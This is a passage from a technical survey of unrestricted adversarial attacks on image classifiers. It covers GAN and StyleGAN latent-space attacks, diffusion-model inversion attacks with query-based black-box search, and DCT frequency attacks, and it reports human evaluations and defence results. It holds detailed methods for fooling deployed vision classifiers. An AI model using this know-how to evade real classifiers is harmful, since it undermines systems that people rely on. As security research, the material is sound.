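The majority vote also leaves some doubt, because all five workers agreed on only about half of the pictures. The rest would not have counted in Brown and colleagues' contest, which required judges to be unanimous.

People are still needed to check whether generated images keep their original label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared five programs that make misclassified test images, two of which use generative models. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images as belonging to the task, but 220 human assessors found that the images did not always keep their original label. The automated checks agreed with people 78% of the time and performed poorly on complex images.

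### Results against trained and certified defences

Song and colleagues tested their attack on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the classifier sorts into male and female). They chose easy tasks so that workers would agree on the labels. Three of the classifiers they attacked had adversarial training against PGD. Two others, one from Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues and one from Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, came with proofs of robustness to L∞ changes of up to 0.1.

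| Victim | Misclassified under a norm-bounded attack | Generated pictures confirmed by workers | The same, with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Adversarially trained, SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Adversarially trained, CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| Certified (Raghunathan), MNIST | at most 35.0% | 86.6% | not tested |
| Certified (Kolter and Wong), MNIST | at most 5.8% | 88.8% | not tested |

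Only the first column of percentages counts failed attacks, so the gap between it and the other two exaggerates the difference. The table still shows that the attacker can find many recognisable pictures that each of these defended networks gets wrong. The averages also hide one class with poor results, in which workers confirmed only 48.3% of the pictures made against the first certified network and 57.3% of those made against the second.

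PGD can also fool the certified networks at similar rates if its perturbation limit rises to 0.31 for one and 0.2 for the other. Song and colleagues therefore showed workers an attacked digit next to a real one and asked which was synthetic. Workers picked out the PGD digits in 92.9% and 87.6% of pairs, and the generated digits in 76.8% and 78.2%. The generated digits were less conspicuous, but workers still spotted them more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

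### Why a certificate does not apply

For the two certified networks, a certificate guarantees that every image within 0.1 of a particular MNIST digit gets the same label as that digit. A generated digit is not a perturbed copy of a real one, and it normally lies more than 0.1 from every real digit, where the guarantee does not apply.

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) measured how far GAN-generated digits lie from the training images. They chose ten that looked much like the training set and searched it for the nearest match to each. The smallest L∞ distance was 0.838, more than eight times the certified limit. A ball around the generated digit itself would only certify the classifier's wrong label.

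The proof therefore still holds, even though the network misclassifies the generated images. One conference reviewer called the comparison with defences built for another threat model "somewhat misleading" and asked Song and colleagues to say more clearly that it was not a fair test of those defences. The published paper says that the result does not break the certified defence.

### An attack or a distribution shift?

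A classifier trained on one distribution of images may do badly on another. The generator may produce slightly odd digits that people can still read but that perhaps any classifier would get wrong. The experiment would then demonstrate distribution shift, and the search would have contributed little. The workers' success at spotting the fakes supports this objection, and another reviewer thought the digits looked "clearly distorted".

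People still recognise the class, which is all that the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires. However, this doesn't show whether the errors come from the generator or from the search. Several experiments help to separate the two.

Most of the generated digits that fooled the targeted network did not fool other networks, so they are not pictures that would defeat any classifier. Song and colleagues took the noise-free digits made against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, removed those that workers had rejected, and tested other networks on the rest. The targeted network misclassified all of them, by construction. The same architecture with ordinary training classified 95.1% correctly, another ordinary network 92.7%, and the two certified networks 77.1% and 84.3%. The first ordinary network's error rate was still higher on these digits (4.9%) than on real ones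 (0.5%). Some of that increase may be normal transfer between networks, and some may occur because the pictures are odd.

Dunn and colleagues provide a second check. Their attack adjusts the generator's parameters until its pictures fool a given victim. The certified victim made far fewer errors on baseline samples from the same GAN without this adjustment. Among the untargeted samples that did fool it, workers saw the intended digit only 66% of the time, compared with 80% for the adjusted GAN. Most of the successes therefore came from adjusting the generator. The objection does apply to one of their other victims, though. Digits made to fool a simple undefended network fooled four of the certified networks less than 3% of the time, but the fifth 48.0% of the time. That fifth network seems to fail on about half of all generated digits, whichever network the attack targeted.

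Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, trained and tested classifiers only on generated pictures, so a shift from photographs to generated pictures cannot explain the errors they found. They took photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes and replaced each with the closest picture that StyleGAN, a more powerful GAN, could make. One classifier labelled 74.72% of these pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.26% when an attacker could move each entry of the latent code by up to 0.02. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained with PGD from 73.31% to 7.23%, although that network kept 38.88% under PGD itself. The experiment assumes that such a small step in the latent code does not change the picture's true class.

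The attacked codes may still be rare even for the generator. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore built a dataset with a known generator: the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated within set limits. They still found misclassified letters by searching over those transformations, though this was harder than searching in pixel space. Training on more letters reduced both the ordinary test error and the attack's success, and they concluded that such adversarial examples are simply generalization errors found by search.

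On this evidence, attacks and distribution shift are less distinct than the objection implies. Anyone who selects inputs for their effect on a classifier changes the distribution it sees, and Song and colleagues attribute both norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks to classifiers' weakness to such changes. The objection is right that a poor generator adds errors of its own, which make the search look more effective than it is.

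### Altering chosen layers of StyleGAN

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses a better generator, StyleGAN, and controls which features of the image change. StyleGAN converts its latent code into style variables, which enter the generator at each of 18 layers, together with random noise. For pictures of bedrooms, the style variables at the coarsest layers determine the camera's viewpoint, those at the middle layers the furniture, and those at the finest layers the colours and materials. The noise affects only small details. An attacker can therefore recolour a room without moving the bed by changing only the style variables at the finest layers.

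The update resembles PGD with style variables $s$ in place of pixels:

$$s^{t+1}=s^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{s}L(f(g(s^{t},\eta)),y_{\text{least}})\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise and $y_{\text{least}}$ is the label to which the victim assigns the lowest probability. The minus sign makes that label more probable. A similar update can change the noise. The attack has no projection step and stops as soon as the victim misclassifies the image, so only the size and number of steps limit how far the styles or noise can move. In untargeted attacks on LSUN, a dataset of scenes and objects, it took an average of 6.8 steps to fool the victim by changing the styles and 3.7 by changing the noise. With a style step of 0.004, ten steps move a style entry by at most 0.04.

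Three workers labelled each of 4,800 attacked LSUN pictures. The majority label was correct for 98.7% of the style-altered pictures and 99.7% of the noise-altered ones, well above the rates for the AC-GAN. Workers took 70.8% of the style-altered pictures for real photographs, compared with 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN pictures. This label check did not cover the attack on a classifier that sorts faces into male and female. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that in this attack some men lost their beards and some women's faces became more masculine, so the attack may have partly changed the class itself in those cases.

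Defences designed for small-norm perturbations did badly against latent-space attacks. A classifier with randomized smoothing (σ = 0.5) correctly classified 63.1% of clean images, 37.8% of images with altered noise and 21.7% of images with altered styles. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) later tested a PGD-trained network on LSUN. The network's accuracy was 56.7% under PGD and 6.3% under the StyleGAN attack.

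### Training on the generated pictures

Adversarial training on norm-bounded examples usually lowers accuracy on clean images, by about eight points in Bunzel's comparison. Poursaeed and colleagues reported a small increase when they trained on images from their own attack, leaving out any that needed more than ten steps because those were more likely to look unrealistic. Clean accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN and from 95.7% to 96.2% on faces. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 78.4% on LSUN and 83.6% on faces.

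The gains in clean accuracy are small, and they are measured against the original network. A network trained on the same number of unaltered StyleGAN pictures would have been a better control, since extra data alone might help. Still, other work makes the effect plausible. Training on latent attacks raised the clean accuracy of Lin and colleagues' classifier from 74.72% to as much as 80.77%, though only on generated pictures. Stutz and colleagues also saw gains, which were smaller where their generative model matched the data poorly.

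Generator quality probably explains why the AC-GAN images had the opposite effect. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on them, clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points on MNIST, 1.4 on SVHN and 1.1 on CelebA. In a plot of image features, the AC-GAN faces also lay apart from real faces, while the StyleGAN faces mixed with them. This is the best evidence that distribution shift played some part in the original results. Poursaeed and colleagues blame the requirement that the victim and the auxiliary classifier disagree, which they think degrades the images. That cannot be the reason on MNIST if they kept the published settings, which gave the auxiliary term zero weight.

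Training a classifier on images from a fixed generator protects it against that generator. It raised accuracy on the attacked AC-GAN digits from 12.8% to 84.5%. Dunn and colleagues also found that adversarial training quickly stopped the AC-GAN attack, but their own attack still worked after 30 rounds of retraining because they readjusted the generator to the new classifier each time.

Protection against pixel attacks is less certain. The 2021 paper by Poursaeed and colleagues reports 39.4% accuracy under PGD for a network trained only on StyleGAN attacks. Lin and colleagues found at most 0.25% accuracy under 50-step PGD for networks trained on latent attacks. The datasets and training differ, but PGD evaluations have often overstated robustness, so the 39.4% result needs testing with a stronger attack.

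### Why diffusion models took over

GANs produced good digits and faces, but varied photographs were harder to generate. Dunn and colleagues could adjust BigGAN, a leading GAN at the time, to fool an ImageNet classifier more than 99% of the time within 40 training steps. Adjusting it for targeted attacks typically cut its Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, from 70 to about 12.

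In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same latent search with GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders, an older and simpler kind of generative model. They started only from pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, so that every error came from the search, and 364 human assessors checked the results. The simpler models did well on MNIST and SVHN. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80% more misclassified pictures that were valid and kept their label.

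## Editing a photograph through the latent space of a diffusion model

Most of the GAN attacks generated pictures from scratch, but a diffusion model lets the attacker start from a real photograph. The attacker converts the photograph into the model's latent space, changes it there, and uses the model to turn it back into a picture. If the edit is small enough, the new picture still shows the same thing, so the attacker can reuse the photograph's label, as in a norm-bounded attack. But the size of the edit is now measured in the latent space, where it is harder to know how a change of a given size will affect the picture.

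### Latent diffusion and DDIM inversion

Most of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that works on a compressed version of the picture. Its encoder turns a 224 × 224 photograph into a grid of 28 × 28 cells with four numbers each, which makes 3,136 numbers instead of 150,528. A decoder turns the grid back into pixels. Let $z_0$ be the compressed photograph. During training, the model sees such grids mixed with random noise $\nu$:

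$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nu.$$

As the step number $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the photograph disappears into the noise. A network learns to predict the noise from $z_t$, $t$ and a text prompt $c$.

When the model generates a picture by DDIM sampling (short for denoising diffusion implicit models), it adds no fresh randomness as it removes the noise, so the same starting grid always leads to the same picture. Each step uses the predicted noise $\hat\nu$ to estimate the clean grid, then mixes that estimate with a smaller amount of the same noise:

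$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\nu}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\nu.$$

Suppose one entry of the grid is 1.1, $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64 and the predicted noise is 0.5. The estimated clean value is (1.1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.0. If $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is 0.81, the entry becomes 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.436 × 0.5 ≈ 1.118.

DDIM inversion runs this arithmetic the other way, from 1.118 back to 1.1. It adds noise to a real photograph so that denoising roughly restores it. The match is not exact because inversion needs the noise prediction at $z_t$ before $z_t$ is known, so it uses the prediction at $z_{t-1}$ instead. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* that this substitution relies on the steps being small. Jiang, Chen and colleagues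 (2025) show in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* that an inverted photograph comes back almost unchanged if the inverted grid is left unmodified, but that adding slight noise to the grid can produce a visibly different picture.

Early denoising steps determine a picture's layout, and late steps determine its details, so an attacker who inverts only the last few steps leaves most of the layout unchanged.

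The prompt also steers the result. In classifier-free guidance, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference by a factor $w$:

$$\hat\nu=\hat\nu(z_t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\hat\nu(z_t,c)-\hat\nu(z_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

An attacker editing a photograph of a burger can use "burger" as the prompt, which helps keep the burger in the picture.

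### Searching with the victim's probabilities

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of editing with queries to the victim model. The attacker can only send images and read the probability the victim assigns to each label (the "score" in the title), with no access to the victim's gradients and no surrogate model.

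Denoising takes 20 steps in total, and the attack inverts the photograph over the last $T=5$. The attacker searches for a small change to the noisy grid that makes an error more likely, denoises by one step, searches again, and continues until the grid is clean. Each search changes the grid by

$$z_{t-1}\leftarrow z_{t-1}+\delta_{t-1},\qquad \|\delta_{t-1}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon=0.1.$$

In the example above, a search could move the entry from 1.118 to anywhere between 1.018 and 1.218.

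The aim of each search is to raise $S(z)$, the logarithm of the probability that the victim gives to the most likely wrong label when it sees the decoded grid. PGD would compute the gradient of $S$ directly. Here the attacker has to estimate it by trial and error, for which Chen and colleagues adapted six existing methods. The most successful, ZOsignSGD, tries $q$ random directions $u_k$ and records how much a small step of size $\eta$ along each one changes $S$:

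$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(z+\eta u_k)-S(z)}{\eta}\,u_k.$$

Each direction gets a positive weight if it helps the attacker and a negative weight if it hurts. The attacker then moves every entry of the grid up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of $\hat g$, as PGD does with pixels.

Each search uses at most $Q$ queries. The attacker searches once before the first denoising step and once after each of the $T=5$ steps, so an image takes at most $(T+1)Q$ queries, which is 6 × 120 = 720 for $Q=120$. Some images take fewer because a search stops as soon as the victim misclassifies the image. The denoising then continues and may restore the correct label, which is one reason to search again after the next step.

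The limit of 0.1 applies to each of the six searches separately. Their changes can add up, and each denoising step transforms the changes made before it, so the limit doesn't bound the distance between the final picture and the photograph in pixels or in the latent space.

### Results on eleven classifiers

Chen and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to attack eleven ordinarily trained classifiers: five convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers, a simpler design that also divides the image into patches. Average accuracy fell from 89.4% to 12.1%. The altered photographs had an FID of 59.6, close to the originals' 57.8. The originals' FID is not zero because they are only a small sample of the set they are compared with. The best transfer attack, APA-GC, reduced average accuracy to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0.

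The comparison is somewhat uneven because APA-GC builds its image on a surrogate and never queries the victim, whereas the query attack can query it 720 times per image. With 360 queries, the query attack left 21.3% accuracy, a weaker result than APA-GC's, although its FID was still much better. The figures for transfer attacks are also averages over many surrogates, and an attacker who picked a good one would do better than average. On the other hand, 720 queries is modest by current standards, and the query attack is faster, taking about 12 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 83 for APA-GC.

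Increasing the number of queries per search from 30 to 240 reduced accuracy on two of the victims from 53.9% to 7.4%. Raising ε from 0.02 to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 22.4%, but raising ε further had no effect. FID stayed between 57.7 and 60.8 in all of these tests. Within this range, then, the attacker is limited mainly by how much they can learn about the victim, and the distance limit matters only when it is very tight.

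Much of the attack's success comes from changing the whole grid at once and from alternating searching with denoising. SimBA, which changes one entry at a time, left average accuracy at 70.8% with the same 720 queries. When the attacker spent 360 queries on the noisiest grid and then denoised without further changes, one victim, the convolutional network ResNet-50, kept 34.5% accuracy, compared with 21.8% when the attacker spread the queries over all the steps. The single search gave a slightly better FID, presumably because it changed the grid only once.

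A classifier is much harder to fool when it returns only its final label, without probabilities. Chen and colleagues also adapted an older label-only attack, which left ResNet-50 at 45.2% accuracy after 7,200 queries, whereas the attack that uses probabilities reduced accuracy to 10.3% after 720. Oddly, the label-only attack did better with fewer queries, leaving accuracy at 37.9% after 360. It uses its queries to move an already misclassified picture closer to the original photograph, so the picture ends up right beside the classifier's decision boundary. Rounding the colours to save the file can then often restore the correct label.

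A pixel norm would not be very informative about these pictures. Chen and colleagues report a pixel error equivalent to about 17 grey levels per value, or an L2 distance of roughly 27. An attack that changed every value by the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 would have an L2 distance of about 6. But most of this difference probably has little to do with the attack, because the pictures from SimBA, most of which the victim classifiers still classify correctly, have an error of about 15 grey levels. Merely passing a photograph through the encoder, the denoising steps and the decoder seems to take it far outside the usual ε-ball.

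### Four adversarially trained victims

The query attack also worked on four adversarially trained networks, all based on the convolutional Inception design. With 720 queries, it cut their average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%. In the main test, an ordinary Inception-v3 network had 5.3% accuracy under attack. Three adversarially trained versions of it had between 7.0% and 10.1%, so the training added less than five percentage points.

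However, these four networks are a weak test of adversarial training. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they were made. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), by a different team, uses the same four and credits them to 2018 papers by groups led by Alexey Kurakin and Florian Tramèr. Both groups trained on one-step attacks, which can leave a network vulnerable to PGD. Tramèr's method, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of those attacks from other networks, mainly to protect against transfer. Today's strongest defences train on multi-step attacks instead and often use much larger networks.

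Jiang and colleagues tested their transfer attacks on a more recent defence, an adversarially trained vision transformer. APA-GC fooled it on 42.1% of images, compared with 71% to 74% for three of the Inception-type networks. Good adversarial training may therefore give some protection against latent edits, at least when the attacker has to rely on transfer. Chen and colleagues did not try the query attack on this kind of network.

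An older attack called ACA fooled the transformer 51.1% of the time, more often than APA-GC did, although APA-GC was well ahead on every other defence in the test. ACA tends to redraw more of the picture, and a robust network may withstand subtle changes but not large ones. If so, some of its errors under ACA may be on images that people would also hesitate to classify.

### What the earlier attacks optimise

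Earlier attacks use gradients from a network the attacker can inspect, either the victim or a surrogate. They differ mainly in what they adjust and how they preserve the original image.

DiffAttack, from the 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues, shares only its name with the attack on purification defences. It inverts a photograph over 5 of 20 steps, as the query attack later did, and then adjusts the noisy grid to minimise a weighted sum of three terms. The first is the negative cross-entropy of the surrogate, so lowering it makes the surrogate err. The other two use the diffusion model's attention maps. Cross-attention maps show which parts of the picture the model associates with words in the prompt, such as "burger". The second term is the variance of these maps, and minimising it spreads the association evenly over the picture, so that the diffusion model can no longer locate the burger.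 Chen and colleagues hoped that a change which misleads both the surrogate and the diffusion model would also mislead other networks. Self-attention maps show which parts of the picture resemble each other, and the third term keeps them close to those of the original photograph to preserve its structure.

Pictures made on ResNet-50 reduced the average accuracy of ten other networks to 39.2%, with an FID of 62.6. The best of five pixel-based transfer attacks reduced accuracy nearly as much, to 40.9%, but had an FID of 79.8. Removing the cross-attention term raised accuracy by only about one point in a test with another surrogate. The number of inverted steps mattered much more to the quality of the pictures. With no other safeguards, the FID was 97.9 with ten inverted steps and 66.7 with five.

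DiffAttack also survives purification better than pixel attacks do. DiffPure raised an attacked Inception-v3 network's accuracy by 21.5 to 55.5 points against the pixel attacks, but by only 13.9 points against DiffAttack. This makes sense because DiffAttack's changes have already passed through a diffusion model, which has removed most of what a denoiser would remove.

ACA, also from 2023, searches along the image manifold, the small part of the latent space that decodes to natural-looking pictures. It inverts the photograph and adjusts the resulting noisy grid, which the diffusion model then turns back into a plausible picture. To save memory, ACA takes the gradient at the last denoising step and multiplies it by a constant, instead of computing the gradient through every step. ACA is better at keeping the picture natural than at preserving its content. Chen and colleagues show an ACA picture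 with an extra aircraft in it, and others in which the scenery around a van or a tank has changed. Fazlija and colleagues later tested both ACA and DiffAttack on human observers.

APA (adversary preferences alignment), the method of Jiang and colleagues, tries to avoid such changes in two stages. The attacker first trains a small add-on to the diffusion model on the one photograph, so that the model tends to reproduce that photograph even from a disturbed grid. The attacker then searches for a grid that fools the surrogate, keeping each entry within 0.4 of its starting value. The search also averages gradients over partly denoised versions of the picture, so that the result depends less on the surrogate. The APA-SG variant uses the same gradient shortcut as ACA, while APA-GC computes the gradient exactly by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. With ResNet-50 as the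 surrogate, APA-GC fooled other networks on 88.0% of images, compared with 75.3% for APA-SG and 59.5% for ACA.

*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the memory problem in another way. Its diffusion process carries two copies of the grid and uses each to update the other. This makes every step exactly reversible, so the computer can reconstruct earlier grids when it needs them, and peak memory fell from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes. IDATA also changes only the grid's low frequencies, which are its coarse patterns. Its success rate against other networks was 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points higher than DiffAttack's, depending on the surrogate, and its pictures were slightly closer to the originals. Switching on the low-frequency restriction lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%, although Pan and colleagues present it as good for both success and image quality. They did not compare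 IDATA with APA.

Another family of attacks needs no photograph. AdvDiff starts from noise and generates a picture of a chosen class, adding a small push along the victim's gradient towards a wrong label at each step. This resembles the AC-GAN attack, except that the attacker intervenes at every denoising step instead of searching for a single code. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses similar pushes but can also copy the important parts of a reference photograph into the picture as it forms. It finds those parts with a saliency map, which marks the regions that most affect the victim's confidence in the correct label. NatADiff, described below, steers the picture towards a mixture of two classes.

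The comparison by Chen and colleagues includes four of these methods. LPIPS measures how much a picture differs from its original by comparing the internal features a neural network computes for each, and identical pictures score 0.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | Accuracy left | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 89.4% | 57.8 | 0 |
| DiffAttack | Inverted grid, with attention maps | 39.4% | 65.4 | 0.143 |
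| ACA | Inverted grid | 38.6% | 64.8 | 0.386 |
| NatADiff | Sampling from noise | 34.3% | 66.1 | No original |
| APA-GC | Inverted grid, after training on the photograph | 17.7% | 72.0 | 0.220 |
| Query attack, 720 queries | Grid at each of the last steps | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 |
| The same, guided towards another class | Grid and noise prediction | 6.1% | 67.4 | 0.164 |

ACA and DiffAttack have almost the same FID, but ACA's pictures are much further from their originals. FID compares sets of pictures, so it cannot show whether an attack has replaced a photograph with a different but equally natural one.

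### When a better attack changes the picture's class

Fooling the classifier conflicts with preserving the photograph, since the easiest way to change the label "burger" is to distort the burger in the picture. Jiang and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system improves its score in a way its designer did not want. When they merged APA's two stages into one and gave similarity to the original more weight, the pictures stayed closer to the originals, but the attack succeeded less often. They also tried adjusting the prompt instead of the grid. This lowered LPIPS to 0.09 and the success rate on other networks to 62.1%, compared with 0.23 and 88.0% for APA-GC.

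Judgements of quality also vary between observers. Jiang and colleagues describe APA's changes as subtle and mostly in the background, but Chen and colleagues found a distorted brick wall and scribbles on a racetrack.

Blemishes like these make an attack easier to notice, but they leave the label intact. Guidance towards another class is a bigger problem. In the last row of the table, the attacker asks the victim at each step for its most likely wrong label, makes that label into a second prompt $c_{\text{wrong}}$, and adds a term to the noise prediction:

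$$\hat\nu=\hat\nu(z_t,\varnothing)+w\,\big[\hat\nu(z_t,c)-\hat\nu(z_t,\varnothing)\big]+s\,\big[\hat\nu(z_t,c_{\text{wrong}})-\hat\nu(z_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

This requires only one extra query per step. With $s=1.5$, average accuracy fell from 12.1% to 7.9% and FID rose to 63.0. With $s=2.5$, accuracy fell to 6.1% and FID rose to 67.4.

The added term makes the diffusion model draw the other class. Suppose the photograph shows a husky and the victim model ranks "wolf" second. The guidance makes the dog more wolf-like. If it goes far enough, the victim correctly classifies the image as a wolf, but the experiment still counts an error because the original label is "husky". A realistic wolf would not raise the FID much either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong guidance can bring in features of the competing class, but they did not ask people what the pictures showed.

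Their own tests give conflicting evidence about how often this happens. Guidance alone, with $s=1.5$, left ResNet-50 at 85.2% accuracy and a vision transformer at 88.8%, so at that strength it rarely turns one class into another. They did not report the same test for $s=2.5$. The less reassuring evidence comes from a simplified demonstration that replaces photographs with points in a plane, drawn from three overlapping clouds that represent three classes. The query attack changed the victim classifier's answer for 10% of the points, and adding guidance raised this to 100%. A classifier trained on such points should put its boundaries roughly where one cloud gives way to the next, so many of the guided points may have moved into another class. The exact shape of each cloud is known, so this would be easy to check, but Chen and colleagues report only how often the classifier's answer changed.

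A safer form of guidance searches for a small change to the original prompt's numerical code instead of naming another class. With 360 queries for the grid and another 305 for the prompt, it left the classifier with 15.4% accuracy at an FID of 60.1. For the strongest search method, spending a similar number of queries on the grid alone worked better, with 12.1% accuracy at an FID of 59.6. The guided attack's advantage therefore comes at least partly from naming the wrong class, which also risks making the image's original label wrong.

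Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, deliberately mix the wrong class into the picture because they want to generate pictures like the photographs that fool classifiers without any attack. They argue that such photographs often contain something associated with the wrong class. Their prompt names both classes, for example "banana and burger", and a weight controls how strongly the picture tends towards the mixture. They keep the weight low so that people should still see a burger, but they measure success only by the share of pictures that classifiers mislabel.

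In its untargeted form, NatADiff picks the wrong class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one, because similar classes are easier to blend. People are also most likely to confuse these classes. A random wrong class avoids this confusion but can ruin the picture. Against one large vision transformer, switching from similar to random classes raised the average success rate from 69.7% to 73.2%, but worsened the FID from 53.9 to 88.0. Collins and colleagues say that visual artefacts inflated the higher success rate.

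Their results also suggest that some of the errors were not caused by an attack. They found that AdvDiff's guidance changes a generated picture only minimally, about as much as a norm-bounded attack would. Such small changes usually transfer badly. PGD examples made on ResNet-50 fooled the other networks on 4% to 12% of images, hardly more than the error rate on unaltered photographs. Yet pictures made with AdvDiff's guidance and random targets fooled other networks on 26% to 40%, whichever surrogate the attacker used. Most likely, the classifiers get roughly a third of these generated pictures wrong even without the guidance, either because the pictures are unusual or because they don't clearly show the requested class. NatADiff uses the same diffusion model, so its success rates probably include many such errors too.

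## Changing or dropping chosen frequencies

IDATA changed only the coarse patterns in a latent grid. An attacker can do something similar to the photograph itself, without a generative model, by splitting it into wave patterns, from broad gradients of light to fine grain, and changing or deleting only some of them. Many such attacks also put an L_p limit on the pixel changes and use frequencies only to narrow the search. AdvDrop and SSAH have no pixel limit, so they rely on the choice of frequencies to keep the picture recognisable.

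### The discrete cosine transform and wavelets

Most of these attacks use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), on which JPEG compression is also based. It turns a square block of $d\times d$ pixel values $X$ into $d\times d$ coefficients $V$:

$$V_{u,v}=\sum_{r=0}^{d-1}\sum_{c=0}^{d-1}X_{r,c}\,w_u(r)\,w_v(c),\qquad w_k(t)=N_k\cos\frac{(2t+1)k\pi}{2d},$$

where $r$ and $c$ number the rows and columns of pixels, $N_0=\sqrt{1/d}$, and $N_k=\sqrt{2/d}$ for every other $k$. Each coefficient gives the strength of one pattern, the product of a vertical and a horizontal wave. The indices $u$ and $v$ count the half-cycles that fit into the block. When both are 0 the pattern is flat, so the coefficient depends only on the block's average brightness. When both are 7, in an 8 × 8 block, the pattern looks much like a chessboard. Colour pictures need one transform per colour channel, and an inverse transform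 (IDCT) recovers the pixels exactly.

The factors $N$ make the transform preserve L2 distance, so changing one coefficient by 22 changes the block by an L2 distance of 22. The transform does not preserve L∞ distance, because each pattern spreads its change over many pixels.

JPEG saves space by rounding. It divides each coefficient by a step size $q$, rounds to the nearest whole number and multiplies by $q$ again:

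$$\hat V=q\cdot\mathrm{round}(V/q).$$

If an 8 × 8 block has a coefficient of 22, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, and the step is 60, then 22/60 ≈ 0.37 rounds to 0 and the pattern disappears from the block. This changes the block by 22 in L2 norm, but no pixel changes by more than about 5.5 grey levels, because the pattern's weight at any pixel is at most √(2/8) × √(2/8) = 0.25. If four such patterns disappear together, their changes can add up to 22 levels at one pixel. Rounding can also strengthen a pattern, since a coefficient of 40 becomes 60.

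A JPEG encoder takes its quantization step sizes from a table based on human vision. Most of the coefficients for fine patterns round to zero, and people hardly notice the loss.

A DCT coefficient describes a whole block and does not show where in the block a detail lies, but wavelet coefficients do. The simplest wavelet, the Haar, replaces each 2 × 2 square of pixels with one scaled average and three differences (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). The averages form a half-size copy of the picture, and repeating the step on that copy extracts coarser detail.

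### Low-frequency attacks with a pixel limit

An attacker who can only query the classifier has to try random changes, and most changes to an image's 150,528 pixel values are useless. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) proposed searching only the lowest frequencies. They transformed the whole image as one block and kept the lowest eighth of the frequencies horizontally and vertically, which leaves 28 × 28 coefficients per colour, or 2,352 in total.

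They first checked that such a small space contains adversarial examples, using Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change that fools the network. On ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on every image both with all the frequencies and with only 2,352 numbers, though this restriction raised the typical L2 distance from about 2.0 to 3.2. With 588 numbers it succeeded on 95.5% of images, and with 147 on 56.0%.

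The boundary attack uses only the classifier's final label. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original photograph by random steps, rejecting any that restore the correct label. Guo and colleagues counted a success once the L2 distance fell below 12.27. This threshold is generous, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a distance of about 12.2. Drawing the random steps from low frequencies cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. For a targeted attack with an L∞ limit of 0.03, low-frequency sampling cut the median from 22,389 to 12,444.

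A smaller search space might explain these savings, whichever frequencies it contains. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this by applying a mask $m$ of zeros and ones to the coefficients of the change δ:

$$\mathrm{FreqMask}(\delta)=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(m\odot\mathrm{DCT}(\delta)\big).$$

The mask kept the lowest, middle, highest or randomly selected frequencies, with the same number of coefficients in each case. For 299 × 299 pixel images, the main setting kept 128 × 128 coefficients per colour channel, or 18.3%. The attack was a version of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. Its L∞ limit was 16/255, or 32/255 for targeted attacks.

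Sharma and colleagues attacked five defended models from a 2017 competition on ImageNet defences. One was trained with ensemble adversarial training, the method from Tramèr's group. The other four added a preprocessing step before that network: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric transformations, or median smoothing. They also attacked NasNet, which had no defence.

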